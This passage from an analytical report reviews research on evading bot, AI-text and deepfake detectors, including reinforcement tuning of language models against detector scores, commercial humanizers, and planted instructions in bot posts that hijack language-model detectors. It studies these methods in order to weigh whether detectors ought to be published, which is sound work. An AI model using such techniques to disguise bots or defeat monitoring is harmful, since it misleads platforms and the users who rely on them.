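An operator can also disguise existing bots. In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) used language models to rewrite bots' posts and to suggest whom each bot should follow or unfollow. They left account age and follower counts alone because a language model can't easily change those. For one version of the rewriting, they trained their own classifier on labelled posts, gave the language model its earlier drafts with the classifier's score for each, and had it try again. In another version, they first gave the model a plain-language explanation of how bot detectors work and let it decide whether the posts or the connections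 were giving the account away.

These edits cut the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%. Detectors built on language models held up better. The evader in these experiments used only a surrogate and general knowledge of how detectors work.

*Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (Orenstein and Birman, 2026) explores a weakness particular to language-model detectors. The study had three small open models, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, label 1,000 bots and 1,000 people from TwiBot-20 as "bot" or "human" based on each account's profile and all its posts. Mistral labeled almost every account human, so only the results for the other two are informative.

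The researchers then either had a language model rewrite the bots' posts or planted instructions in the posts to distract the detector from its task. The figures below for rewriting are averages over three language models.

| Change to the bots' posts | Llama's accuracy | Gemma's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 89.3% |
| Plain rewriting | 81.0% | 63.8% |
| Rewriting with sample posts to imitate | 89.3% | 63.5% |
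| Rewriting guided by a separate classifier | 85.7% | 57.3% |
| Rewriting guided by tone and topic | 82.5% | 57.4% |
| Planted instructions, most damaging type | 42.1% | 46.1% |

The reported drop of up to 48% comes from the planted instructions. Under the most damaging type, Llama caught 19 of the 1,000 bots and still wrongly flagged 177 people, so its accuracy fell below 50%. The operator needs no scores or surrogate for this attack, and only has to know or guess that a language model reads the posts. The attack would not affect a random forest that counts replies.

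The effects of rewriting on Llama are harder to interpret because its accuracy also changed between tests without any attack. When Orenstein and Birman repeated the no-attack test about six months later, Llama's accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 84.9% and Gemma's from 89.3% to 79.5%. They suggest that model updates may be the cause. Some of the differences in Llama's column are no larger than its drop in the repeat test.

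They also built a defence called LSABRE. Several combinations of model and instructions first vote on whether someone has tampered with an account's posts. If the vote is yes, the detector receives its task with added safeguards, such as a warning about manipulated text. The ensemble was necessary because no single safeguard worked against every attack, and some made detection worse. Against planted instructions, merely warning that the text might be manipulated lowered Llama's average accuracy from 49% to 39%.

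Averaged over Llama and Gemma, accuracy fell from 90% to 73% after the attacks and rose to 86% with LSABRE. The share of bots caught fell from 93% to 56%, then rose to 86% with LSABRE.

Orenstein and Birman describe this as robustness to adaptive attacks, but the evaders in their tests did not adapt to LSABRE. The tests used plain rewriting and a fixed set of planted instructions, and the researchers had chosen LSABRE's components because they did well against those same attacks. The code is public, so an operator could train evaders against LSABRE.

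LSABRE also wrongly flags 13% of real people as bots, a rate the researchers call low. If 5% of a platform's accounts were fake, as Meta estimates for Facebook, about three-quarters of the accounts it flagged would belong to real people.

### What the evaders needed from the detector

None of these evaders used a detector's internals. GenBot worked from a description, ACORN learned from getting caught, the bots in Jin and Liao's simulation used scores, and GraphMind learned from human data alone. So hiding a detector's weights while still answering queries would have made little difference in these experiments.

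It is harder to say how much worse the evaders would have done without any information from the detector. None of these studies ran one evader against one detector several times with increasing access, which is how to find out. Two made similar comparisons, and in both, more feedback helped in one case and hurt in the other. In Orenstein and Birman's tests, guidance from a classifier made rewriting 6.5 points more effective against Gemma and 4.7 points less effective against Llama. In Jin and Liao's simulation, the profile editor that trained on a surrogate raised survival by 12 points against the random forest and lowered it by 26 points against the graph network. Neither comparison isolates the effect of access to the detector, because the classifier was not the detector under attack, and the profile editor gave the bot a new ability as well as more information.

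Jin and Liao advise platforms to "think twice before releasing any information relevant to their bot detector", including the scores it gives. Their bots learned from such scores, getting a new one after each of 100,000 training steps against the random forest and 200,000 against the graph network. If a public checker allowed 1,000 queries a day, that training would take 100 to 200 days, and collecting scores for a million accounts to build the profile editor's surrogate would take almost three years. Someone who had downloaded the detector, or trained a close copy from public data, would have no query limit.

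Public data on real accounts was the only thing every evader in these studies had, and they used it to imitate people, train a surrogate or practise. Withholding datasets might therefore slow evaders more than withholding models. The effect would probably be limited, because anyone can collect examples of human behaviour from public profiles, and operators can use their own suspended accounts as labelled examples.

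None of these studies tested bots on a live platform. Le and colleagues chose not to try ACORN even on Botometer, to reduce the risk of misuse. The researchers mostly trained their own detectors on Twitter data from 2022 or earlier, and some of those detectors worked badly from the start. A platform also has private signals that these detectors lacked, and an operator could lose an account there with each failed attempt. The survival rates are therefore probably higher than they would be on a live platform. But the language models used for the rewriting and for building the networks were small or are now old, and an operator today can use much stronger ones.

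## Language models trained against text detectors

Training a language model against a text detector is easier than training a bot against an account detector. A language model can write thousands of texts in an hour, and the detector returns a score for each one. A bot has to take an action each time to get feedback, and it may lose its account by doing so.

### A detector's score as the reward

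Write *h(y)* for a detector's score of a text *y*, turned round so that a higher number means "more human". Let π₀ be the original language model and π the version in training. The evader wants the π that

maximises *E[h(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)*.

The first term is the average score the detector gives π's texts for seeming human. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π's choice of words has drifted from that of the original model, π₀. It is zero if the two models write identically, and it grows as π writes more text that π₀ rarely would. The weight β sets how strongly this drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the model can earn a high reward by writing nonsense that the detector scores as human.

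Suppose, with invented numbers, that one version of the model has an average human score of 0.80 and a drift of 0.5, while another has a score of 0.95 and a drift of 4. If β is 0.1, their scores after the drift penalty are 0.75 and 0.55, so training favours the first version. If β is 0.01, they are about 0.80 and 0.91, so training favours the second, which has drifted further.

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*, trained Llama-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to evade text detectors. Using detector scores directly as rewards worked badly, so they had the model write two continuations of the same opening and tuned it to prefer the one the detector scored as more human. Their main target was a detector OpenAI published in 2019. After less than a day of tuning, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.63. The model's perplexity,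 which measures how badly it predicts human writing, rose only from 8.7 to 9.0.

With a looser penalty, AUROC fell to 0.30, so the detector usually scored the model's text as more human than text written by people. Loosening the penalty further eventually ruins the text. One version tuned against GPTZero, a commercial detector, lowered the AUROC to 0.06, but its abstract about brain imaging changed topic to British battalions lost at Singapore.

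In a test on creative writing, Originality, another commercial detector, caught 89% of a small chat model's stories while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. Two hours of tuning the model reduced the detection rate to 32%, and a second round reduced it to 23%.

The evader in these experiments needed only the detector's scores. Fewer than 10,000 queries were enough for useful evasion, and those queries typically cost less than $150 from the commercial detectors. A public checker that allowed 1,000 queries a day would supply them in ten days, whereas the bots in Jin and Liao's simulation would have needed 100 to 200 days. The training also carried over to kinds of writing the model hadn't trained on. A chat model tuned on general instructions lowered the OpenAI detector's AUROC on essays from 0.83 to 0.43.

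### Tuning without any detector

A language model can also be trained to evade detectors without using their scores. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) had language models write news articles from the headlines of real BBC stories. Without using any published detector's scores, they tuned the models to prefer the human version of each story to their own. They then tested the tuned models on detectors that included MAGE, which was trained on the output of 27 language models and some articles from the same BBC collection.

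At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human articles, MAGE caught 99.7% of the articles by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After the researchers tuned the Llama model, MAGE caught between 6% and 18%, depending on how they chose the training examples. The detection rate of RADAR, a detector trained against a model that rewrites text to escape detection, fell from 99.5% to between 57% and 76%.

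Even before the tuning, MAGE caught only 5% of Llama's articles at a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of human articles. Tuning reduced detection less for a smaller model, Gemma, where one round lowered MAGE's F1 only from 0.71 to about 0.65.

This weakens the case for keeping detectors secret, since an evader with a few thousand human articles and no access to a detector made detection much less accurate. Detector scores might still help evaders, but Pedrotti and colleagues did not run the same tuning with those scores for comparison.

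### Whether evasion carries over to other detectors

Suppose a university publishes a text detector and a platform keeps a different one secret. An operator can train a language model against the university's detector for as long as he likes, but this threatens the platform only if the model's text also evades the platform's detector.

Nicks and colleagues tested whether the model they had tuned against OpenAI's public detector also evaded four commercial detectors. Originality's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.69. Tuning against Originality itself lowered it to 0.62, so tuning against the public detector was nearly as effective. AUROC hardly changed for Winston (0.53 to 0.46), GPTZero (0.57 to 0.63) and Sapling (0.75 to 0.76). Winston and GPTZero had been little better than guessing on these short passages, so their scores had little room to fall. The paper's introduction gives an average drop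 of 0.15 for commercial detectors, but the average across these four is about 0.08, nearly all of it from Originality.

*Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, June 2026) makes it easier to separate transfer from other effects. The study used MAGE's scores to train a model to rewrite machine-written text so that a detector would pass it, while requiring the rewrites to stay close enough to the originals in meaning. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that passed each detector.

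| Detector | Unchanged text | Plain rewriting, no detector | Rewriter trained against MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 1% | 3% | 73% |
| OpenAI's 2019 detector | 32% | 47% | 58% |
| RADAR | 28% | 26% | 36% |
| Binoculars | 47% | 74% | 92% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% | 74% | 91% |

Training against MAGE raised the share of texts that got past MAGE by 70 percentage points over plain rewriting, and the share that got past the other detectors by 10 to 18 points. The last column alone makes this transfer look stronger. It shows more than 90% of the texts getting past Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, two detectors that look for statistical patterns and that the rewriter had not been trained against. But about half of the unchanged texts also got past them, as did 74% of the texts that a language model had simply reworded.

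Wang and colleagues then trained a second rewriter against RADAR. On texts from a benchmark called RAID, the second rewriter passed MAGE 19% of the time, compared with 86% for the rewriter trained against MAGE. It still got 98% of its texts past OpenAI's detector, 87% past Binoculars and 84% past Fast-DetectGPT. The two rewriters also learned from different texts, which may explain some of the drop from 86% to 19%.

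Training against MAGE transferred no better to RADAR. The MAGE-trained rewriter passed RADAR 65% of the time on RAID texts, while plain rewriting passed it 72% of the time in the study's other test on RAID.

Two more studies report much stronger transfer. In *Does It Appear Less AI-Generated?* (2026), a rewriter trained on one detector's feedback got at least 99% of its texts past three unseen detectors. At least one of the three was easy to evade, since translating a text into another language and back got past it 99.8% of the time. In *StealthRL* (2026), a rewriter trained against two detectors also evaded two others. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars caught 0.2% of its texts and MAGE caught 8.9%.

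Wang and colleagues ran the same rewriter against MAGE on their own texts. With MAGE's threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, 79% of the rewritten texts passed, but only 2% passed with the threshold at 0.5. The rewriter had lowered most scores below the first threshold, which is much higher, but not below 0.5. A study can therefore report excellent transfer or almost none for the same evader, depending on the threshold. Rewriting made the texts easier for RADAR to detect, with 1% passing compared with 28% of unchanged ones.

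### What decides whether it carries over

A model tuned to evade one detector tends to evade others that work the same way. Originality, like OpenAI's detector, is a general language model of the RoBERTa family fine-tuned on examples of human and machine text, which probably explains why its performance dropped so much when that of its three competitors didn't. DetectGPT and DetectLLM both reword a passage slightly and measure how much less probability a language model assigns to the result. When Nicks and colleagues tuned against DetectGPT, DetectLLM's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.54, while the OpenAI detector's rose slightly.

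Evasion can also transfer in only one direction. In *MASH*, Gu, Li and Hu (2026) found that evasion learned against detectors trained on labelled examples also worked against a statistical detector, but evasion learned against the statistical detector did not carry over to the trained ones. Most of the earlier results fit this pattern. Tuning against three of the four statistical detectors left OpenAI's detector at 0.86 or above, but tuning against the fourth lowered it to 0.58. If the pattern holds, publishing a trained classifier puts more of other people's detectors at risk than publishing a statistical method does.

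Nicks and colleagues suggest that the quality of the published detector also matters. Tuning a model against the two detectors it fooled most completely, which ended with AUROCs of 0.32 and 0.20, barely helped it evade other detectors. Tuning against three that resisted better, which ended between 0.61 and 0.63, helped much more. They think a weak detector has quirks that a model can exploit without making its text more human, whereas a model can beat a strong detector only by removing features that other good detectors also use. If so, the better a detector is, the more publishing it would weaken the others. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a handful of detectors and one of them, DetectGPT, doesn't fit the trend.

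Evasion may also transfer between detectors because most of them learn from similar collections of text and so have the same gaps. In the Voight-Kampff task, some teams generate text and others submit detectors to catch it. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026) reports that imitating sample human texts failed completely, while writing in an unusual literary register or narrative form worked because detectors had seen nothing like it in training. Retraining a detector on minor grammatical tricks cut the success of those tricks to 2.5% or less. Adding real prose in the unusual register to its training data did not help, and 85% of the generated texts in that register still evaded detection. However, other users would easily notice a bot that wrote in an odd literary style.

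Private training data gives some protection. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on reviews of papers submitted to one scientific conference. Their MAGE-trained rewriter weakened this detector's ranking of human and machine reviews less than it weakened the rankings of general-purpose detectors. So a platform that fine-tunes a standard model on public data is probably the most exposed to what other people publish, and a platform that trains on its own users' posts is less exposed.

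*Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab for evaluating generative language model quality* (Tommasel and Rodriguez, 2026), a September 2026 entry to the same competition, shows that an evader can be less effective when its developers guess wrong about the target detector. Tommasel and Rodriguez could not access the competition's detectors, so they trained a stand-in modelled on one of the previous year's best and tuned a small Llama model against it. The stand-in had an F1 score of 99% in validation, and 65 of the tuned model's 66 texts evaded it, compared with one of 66 for the untuned model. Against the real detectors, their two entries ranked sixth and seventh, in the middle of the field.

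Their result of 65 out of 66 also depended on repeated attempts. The system wrote up to ten versions of each text and kept one that the stand-in passed. With one attempt per text, 39 of the 66 got through.

### The style that remains

Nicks and colleagues concluded that people should stop relying on text detectors, because evaders could train against any new one in the same way. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) replied in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* that the tuning hides only some of the evidence.

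Their detector, StyleDetect, uses a neural network trained to place texts by the same author close together, whatever the topic. It measures how close a new text is to 100 texts known to come from a language model. The researchers used the method of Nicks and colleagues to tune three open models to write Reddit comments that would fool Fast-DetectGPT. AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35 for Fast-DetectGPT and from 0.66 to 0.34 for Binoculars, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for StyleDetect. When they tuned the models against StyleDetect itself, its AUROC was still 0.96.

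StyleDetect had an advantage because its 100 example texts came from the same models before tuning, and a platform wouldn't usually know which model an operator had started from. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers gave the same texts to a detector that compares meaning instead of style, and it scored only 0.66. They also report that StyleDetect still performed well when its examples came from other language models.

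They think the tuning fails because making a text "less like a machine" doesn't give it the style of any particular person, and people's styles differ. One tuned model wrote a comment about *Game of Thrones* that ended "A testament to George R.R. Martin's captivating narrative." Many readers would recognise that sentence as a chatbot's without any software.

Rivera Soto and colleagues trained a rewriter both to imitate a specific person from a few samples of their writing and to fool a detector. On single texts, it got past all nine detectors they tried, including three based on style.

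The imitating rewriter did worse when the detectors could average their scores over several texts from the same source. On Reddit comments, the ordinary tuned model became detectable with five texts, and the imitating rewriter with about 50. On blog posts, which were unlike its training data, the rewriter was also detectable with five. This matters more for bots than for someone trying to get one essay past a teacher, because a platform keeps every account's history. The account in the earlier example, which posts 40 times a day, would supply 50 texts before the end of its second day.

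### What evasion costs the evader

In tests by Wang and colleagues, a rewriter trained only to evade detection got 90% of its texts past MAGE. When training also required it to preserve meaning, it got 73% past, but its texts' similarity to the originals rose from 0.80 to 0.86 on a scale up to 1. Plain rewriting, with no attempt to evade detection, scored 0.85, so the constrained rewriter kept the meaning about as well.

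GPT-4 and human judges disagreed about the fluency of the model that Nicks and colleagues tuned under a strong penalty. GPT-4 preferred its text to the original model's 55% of the time, while humans preferred the original's by a similar margin. Under the weakest penalty, GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's text only 41% of the time. When Pedrotti and colleagues asked people to pick out the machine-written article in a pair, tuning made Llama's articles easier to spot and Gemma's harder, though most people did little better than guessing in either case.

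Tommasel and Rodriguez found that their model evaded the stand-in detector by writing more simply. Its average text shrank from 551 words to 374, its sentences became easier to read, and a smaller share of its words were distinct. The share of repeated three-word sequences rose from 4% to 11%. Without the drift penalty, the fully tuned model just repeated the same words. They conclude that passing a detector is not evidence of human-like writing.

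Shorter, more repetitive writing may lower a student's marks, but it matters much less to an operator, because social media posts are short and plain anyway, and a simple slogan posted by 200 accounts doesn't need a rich vocabulary. The loss of quality therefore protects platforms less than schools. The requirement that a rewrite stay similar in meaning to the original matters more to the operator, since a post that no longer makes the intended claim is useless.

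### Restyled fake news

Some detectors try to identify false news articles, usually by learning from articles that people have labelled true or false. Much of what they learn is style, so a false story written like a tabloid article is easier to flag than the same story written like a news agency report.

Language models make it easy to change an article's tone. *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (2024) had language models write false versions of news articles. Without being told to, the models largely kept the originals' neutral, informative style, and classifiers fine-tuned to detect fake news often classified the false versions as real. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) studies articles whose emotional tone a language model has altered. Restyling can change a classifier's verdict without changing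 the facts in the article.

An evader can restyle text to fool a detector without having a published one, if they know that style influences the verdict. The defender benefits more from having the detector at hand. Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, had a language model write instructions for restyling articles, searched for the instructions that made articles hardest for their detector to classify, and retrained the detector on the results. They report that it became more accurate and harder to fool. An evader could run a similar search, but here the detector's owner uses it to improve the detector. The retraining still can't make a classifier check facts.

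### How good current detectors are

Much of the evidence on training against detectors concerns older or weaker ones. The best detectors in 2026 make very few mistakes on text that nobody has tuned to evade them. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 texts by GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and on 200 human texts. Both detectors flagged all of the AI texts and none of the human ones. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) scored seven detectors, giving 0.982 to Pangram, 0.909 to GPTZero, 0.897 to both Originality and the open-source ImBD, and less to the other open-source detectors. So the detectors that anyone can download and train against without limit are mostly not the best ones.

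General-purpose language models have now caught up with the specialised detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, compared them on about 36,000 documents from public benchmarks. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Among 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Gemini had only a written instruction and no training as a detector. (One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs.)

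The models could also often tell which company's model had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, which fits the finding that models have a recognisable style. But it was right for only 20% of texts from eight other developers, many of whose models anyone can download and tune.

These tests provide little evidence about evaders because they used untuned models, and the documents in the largest comparison averaged 751 words, far longer than most social media posts. Even so, an evader would have to reduce detection much more to beat a detector that catches 97% of ordinary machine text and flags almost no human text than to beat the OpenAI detector in 2024, which had an AUROC of 0.84 before the language model was tuned.

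The same progress makes it harder to keep a training signal away from evaders. Anyone can ask a leading language model whether a text looks machine-written, and unlike Pangram's score, the answer can include reasons and quotes from the passages that influenced it. Desai and colleagues put the price at $27 per 1,000 documents for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $376 for Pangram. None of these studies tuned a model against such answers, and the company that runs the model could notice someone submitting thousands of variants and cut them off. It could not do this if the evader had downloaded the model, but the best downloadable model in the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, judged 83% of texts correctly, against 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. In 2024, GPT-4o judged 55% correctly.

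## Whether real operators learn from published detectors

The experiments with bots and language models show what a determined evader could learn from a detector. It is harder to find out whether people who run bots for a living learn from detectors, because they rarely explain their choices.

Operators may read how a detector works and change the features it checks. They may lose a batch of accounts and, without reading anything, change whatever they think gave the accounts away. Or they may ignore detection and switch to a newer language model or video generator that makes fewer mistakes. Their fakes become more convincing in all three cases, but publishing the detector helped them only in the first. Each case would produce a different pattern.

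| Explanation | When the fakes improve | What improves | Who improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators learn from a publication | Soon after it appears, even where no platform has acted | The published signs, while unpublished flaws remain | People who read it |
| Operators learn from removals | After accounts disappear | Whatever the platform acts on, published or not | Operators who lost accounts |
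| The tools get better | When a new tool comes out | Many flaws at once, including ones nobody had described | Everyone who uses the tool, honest users included |

An operator's own words are better evidence than any of these patterns. If a tool's documentation or an internal memo credits a publication, there is little doubt that the operator learned from it.

Removals can also make bots seem to have improved even if their operators have learned nothing. If a platform suspends the crude bots and misses the convincing ones, a researcher who looks a year later will find mostly convincing ones.

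People may also become more careful just because they know someone is checking. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), writers argued for or against a position, and some of them first saw a warning about AI detection. Judges compared 1,999 pairs of texts, each with one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time. The warning alone produced this small effect, so a change in behaviour after someone announces a detector doesn't prove that anyone learned its method.

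### The Wikipedia guide

In January 2026, Siqi Chen turned Wikipedia's guide to machine-written articles into *Humanizer*, a set of instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to find and remove signs of machine writing in a text. The documentation credits the guide by name, and the version history lists a complete rewrite based on the guide's raw text. The next version gave before-and-after examples for all 24 patterns. One replaces "serves as" with "is", and another cuts claims that some event marked a pivotal moment. Later versions raised the number of patterns to 29 and added a second pass, in which the model checks its own rewrite for text that still looks obviously machine-made.

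This is the clearest link between a published list of signs and a tool for avoiding them. Chen names the guide as his source, so neither account removals nor better language models can explain the link.

It is less clear that Chen needed the guide. Ilyas Lebleu, a founder of the volunteer group behind it, told 404 Media in *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* that the editors had reproduced the suspicious styles with ChatGPT, which anyone else could do. But the guide distils patterns from many thousands of examples, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025), and that would be tedious for one person to repeat. Publication saved Chen this work, even if he could have found the patterns himself.

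The tool has spread quickly. Nous Research, an AI company, installs Chen's *Humanizer* by default with its Hermes agent, so some people who have never read the Wikipedia guide now have software that applies it.

There is little evidence that the tool defeats software detectors. For Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder*, a reporter had Claude write about 50 words on artificial intelligence and ran them through the tool. It removed some promotional and vague phrases and made the text chattier, but GPTZero still rated the result 100% machine-written. One short text isn't enough to draw a firm conclusion, but the result fits the suspicion that trained detectors rely on patterns no human reader would write down. The article also raises the possibility that if every chatbot avoids the same words and constructions, their absence could become a new sign of machine writing.

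The editors wrote the guide for Wikipedia, so some of its signs, such as listing the newspapers that have covered a subject, would rarely appear in a post on X. The tool's documentation does not connect it with disinformation, and Chen offers it to people who want their writing to sound natural. An operator could use it in the same way, but this case shows only that a published list of signs became an evasion tool.

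### Services that sell evasion

Commercial rewriting services, often called *humanizers*, openly sell detector evasion, which Chen's tool only implies. They reword machine-written text so that detectors will score it as human. Pangram examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools in *DAMAGE* (2025). Humanizers' customers include students and marketers, who may generate hundreds of blog posts and want search engines to treat them as human work.

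The services make their purpose clear, and they can easily measure their success. Public leaderboards now run 11 to 14 humanizers every month on fixed sets of texts and publish the rewrites with their scores from commercial detectors. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) used the October 2026 results from one of these, the AI Humanizer Benchmark, which covered 33 source texts, 11 services and seven detectors, for a total of 2,541 scores that month.

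Nicks and colleagues needed fewer than 10,000 queries to tune a language model to evade a detector, and the leaderboard publishes about that many scores every four months. These scores would be less useful to an evader than scores for his own texts, but they include scores for his competitors' rewrites, so he can see which ones got past the detectors. The companies that make the detectors never published their models, but they sold access to the scores, which other people published.

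On average, the seven detectors gave text from the worst service a 0.13 probability of being written by a human, and text from the best service 0.96. Nine of the 11 services scored 0.60 or more. All 11 reword text, so rewording alone doesn't guarantee evasion. The successful services may have trained or tested against detectors, or they may just use better language models, and we can't tell which from the leaderboard scores.

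A humanizer can completely reverse a detector's verdict. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) gives an example based on a political science paper, where humanizing lowered both the Pangram and GPTZero scores from 1 to 0. The researchers chose this example because it had the largest drop, so it doesn't show what usually happens.

The rewrites often damage the text. Wang, Zhu and Chen checked whether numbers, names and quoted passages survived. Each service changed or dropped at least one in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted passages, many of which were only sample phrases, but ten of the 11 services also altered a number or a name in at least a fifth of the documents. A student may not notice these changes, but an operator attacking a particular politician needs the service to keep the politician's name.

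An operator can probably avoid this. The same study tested a publicly downloadable humanizer with 12 billion parameters on texts from US government agencies. The humanizer kept at least 97% of the numbers and names. Four downloadable detectors had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.69 on its rewrites. Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between stated options, reached 0.86 when asked who had produced the text, but it also judged 24% of the human originals to be machine-written at a threshold of 0.5.

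Detector companies respond too. In 2025, Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check students' work, added a feature for recognising humanized text (THE Journal, *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools*, 2025). Undetectable AI, one of the best-known services, has combined a detector with a rewriter since May 2023. Early tests found that its rewrites were much harder to detect, but in the October 2026 results it had the lowest score of the 11. The tests used different detectors, so this only weakly suggests that detectors caught up with it.

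Commercial evaders learn from detectors they can query, or at least compete on detector scores. Their known customers are students and marketers. A bot operator could buy the same service cheaply, but we can't tell from this market how many do.

### Deepfakes without blinking

Early deepfake videos often showed people who hardly blinked. *In Ictu Oculi* (Li, Chang and Lyu, 2018) describes a detector that looks for this flaw. People usually blink every two to ten seconds, but the generators had learned faces mostly from photographs, which rarely show closed eyes. Li, Chang and Lyu estimated that a random photograph catches someone mid-blink about 7.5% of the time. The share is lower among photographs people choose to post.

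Lyu also published a way to evade the detector. *Detecting 'Deepfake' Videos in the Blink of an Eye*, an essay for general readers published before the 2018 US midterm elections, explained that makers of fakes could add blinking by training on pictures of people with their eyes closed, or on video instead of photographs.

In June 2019, Lyu wrote in The Conversation's *Detecting deepfakes by looking closely reveals a way to protect against them* that the latest deepfakes had "adapted" and that his group had moved on to other flaws. He was more explicit in Verizon's *Media Forensics*, saying that people quickly notice a detection algorithm and develop ways around it. That article also reports that blinking in deepfakes became more normal after he published his paper.

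Both the timing and the choice of flaw fit learning from a publication. When the blinking improved, the faces still had distorted edges, and the nose often pointed in a slightly different direction from the head. Lyu's group built its next detectors on those flaws, which he thought would be harder to fix.

But his own remedy suggests another explanation. A few minutes of video contain thousands of pictures of one face at many angles, so anyone who wanted a better deepfake had a good reason to train on video. That would have fixed the blinking even if the maker had never heard of the paper. Blinking was also the easiest flaw to fix, so it would probably have disappeared first either way.

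The 2019 essay doesn't count blinks in deepfakes made before and after the paper, or identify anyone who made the change because of it. A count would help, especially if it compared makers who trained on photographs with makers who trained on video. If the photograph users had started adding pictures of closed eyes, that would be good evidence that they had read about the detector.

All of these accounts also come from one person, Lyu. He examines deepfakes for a living and was well placed to notice the change, so I give his testimony some weight, but I don't count each interview as a separate confirmation.

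The flaws he turned to next have since disappeared too. Lyu writes in a University at Buffalo article (2026) that the newest video models produce stable faces, without the flicker and warping around the eyes and jaw that used to expose a fake. Better tools are the likelier explanation here, because many flaws disappeared together. Companies such as OpenAI and Google also sell video generators to customers who would want realistic faces even if nobody were trying to detect fakes.

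### Successive generations of spambots

Researchers often describe bots as evolving in response to detectors. The best-known evidence comes from *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* by Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), who collected several kinds of Twitter account and checked years later which ones Twitter had removed.

| Group | Average year of account creation | Still active |
|---|---|---|
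| Genuine users | 2011 | 96.5% |
| Bots posting scam links | 2014 | 1.0% |
| Fake followers bought online | 2012 | 25.4% |
| Spammers from an older study | 2009 | 88.9% |
| Bots reposting a candidate for mayor of Rome | 2012 | 95.2% |
| Bots promoting a phone app | 2014 | 96.1% |
| Bots advertising Amazon products | 2011 | 99.6% |

The researchers considered the last three groups, the "social spambots," a new generation. The Rome bots used stolen photographs and invented biographies, and had thousands of followers. They posted a few quotations and songs a day and reposted the candidate's messages within minutes. Some real users tried to start conversations with them.

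Twitter had suspended fewer than 5% of the accounts in each of these three groups, and paid reviewers who could recognise older bots missed most of the new ones. BotOrNot caught only 21% of the Rome bots but 95% of the Amazon bots. A method that compared accounts' sequences of actions caught 97% of the Rome bots and 86% of the Amazon bots.

Some of these bots were very convincing, but their dates don't fit a simple story of operators learning from BotOrNot. BotOrNot opened in May 2014, while the Rome and Amazon accounts were created, on average, in 2012 and 2011. Their operators could have changed the accounts' behaviour later, or read earlier papers on spam detection. But the crude scam-link bots were newer than either group, so the "generations" are partly different kinds of business operating at the same time.

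A scam-link account needs only a few clicks before Twitter suspends it, and a replacement is cheap. But the marketing firm behind the Rome bots needed real voters to follow them, so it had a reason to make the bots look human even if no detector existed.

The Amazon bots, by contrast, don't seem to have changed enough to evade a public service that could identify nearly all of them. Their operators had little reason to change them, because Twitter had suspended none of the bots, and a published detector puts pressure on an operator only if somebody acts on its results.

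The evidence that spambots learned from published detectors is therefore weak. Removal probably played a larger part by eliminating the crude accounts, and the study can't show how much operators learned from those removals.

### The fox8 botnet

In 2023, researchers at Indiana University found a network of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts, known as fox8, that used ChatGPT to write posts. They found it because some accounts had posted ChatGPT's stock refusals, in which it identifies itself as a language model.

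The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* describes accounts that used stolen pictures, promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites, and replied to and reposted one another. The text classifiers available at the time couldn't distinguish them from human accounts, but their coordination patterns revealed them.

The fox8 operator left in error messages that he could have removed with one line of code filtering out any post containing the phrase "AI language model". He also didn't reduce the interaction among his accounts, though researchers had been publishing detectors based on coordination for about a decade. An operator who had tested his bots against detectors would probably have fixed both problems, starting with the error messages. The fox8 posts got past the text classifiers because ChatGPT writes fluently, and no one had to train it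 to evade them.

The fox8 operator had better tools, and the case is some evidence against the idea that operators follow the research. It may not generalise, though. Researchers found fox8 because its operator was careless, and a careful operator with the same tools would have left no error messages to search for. Careless operators will always be overrepresented among known botnets, so a collection of crude operations can't show that skilled ones are rare.

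### Influence operations after exposure

Influence operations, which covertly try to shift political opinion, should provide a good test because platforms and AI companies publish threat reports on how particular operations worked. Researchers can then look at what the same people do next.

A platform usually removes an operation's accounts before it publishes a report on them. The operator learns how investigators found his accounts at about the same time as he loses them, so a later change in his methods could be a response to either. Operations that the report doesn't mention are more informative. If they drop a method soon after a report describes it, without having lost any accounts, they probably read the report. Internal documents would be better evidence still, though an operator who discusses a report may not be planning to hide better, since a contractor can also show it to a client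 as proof that the campaign got noticed.

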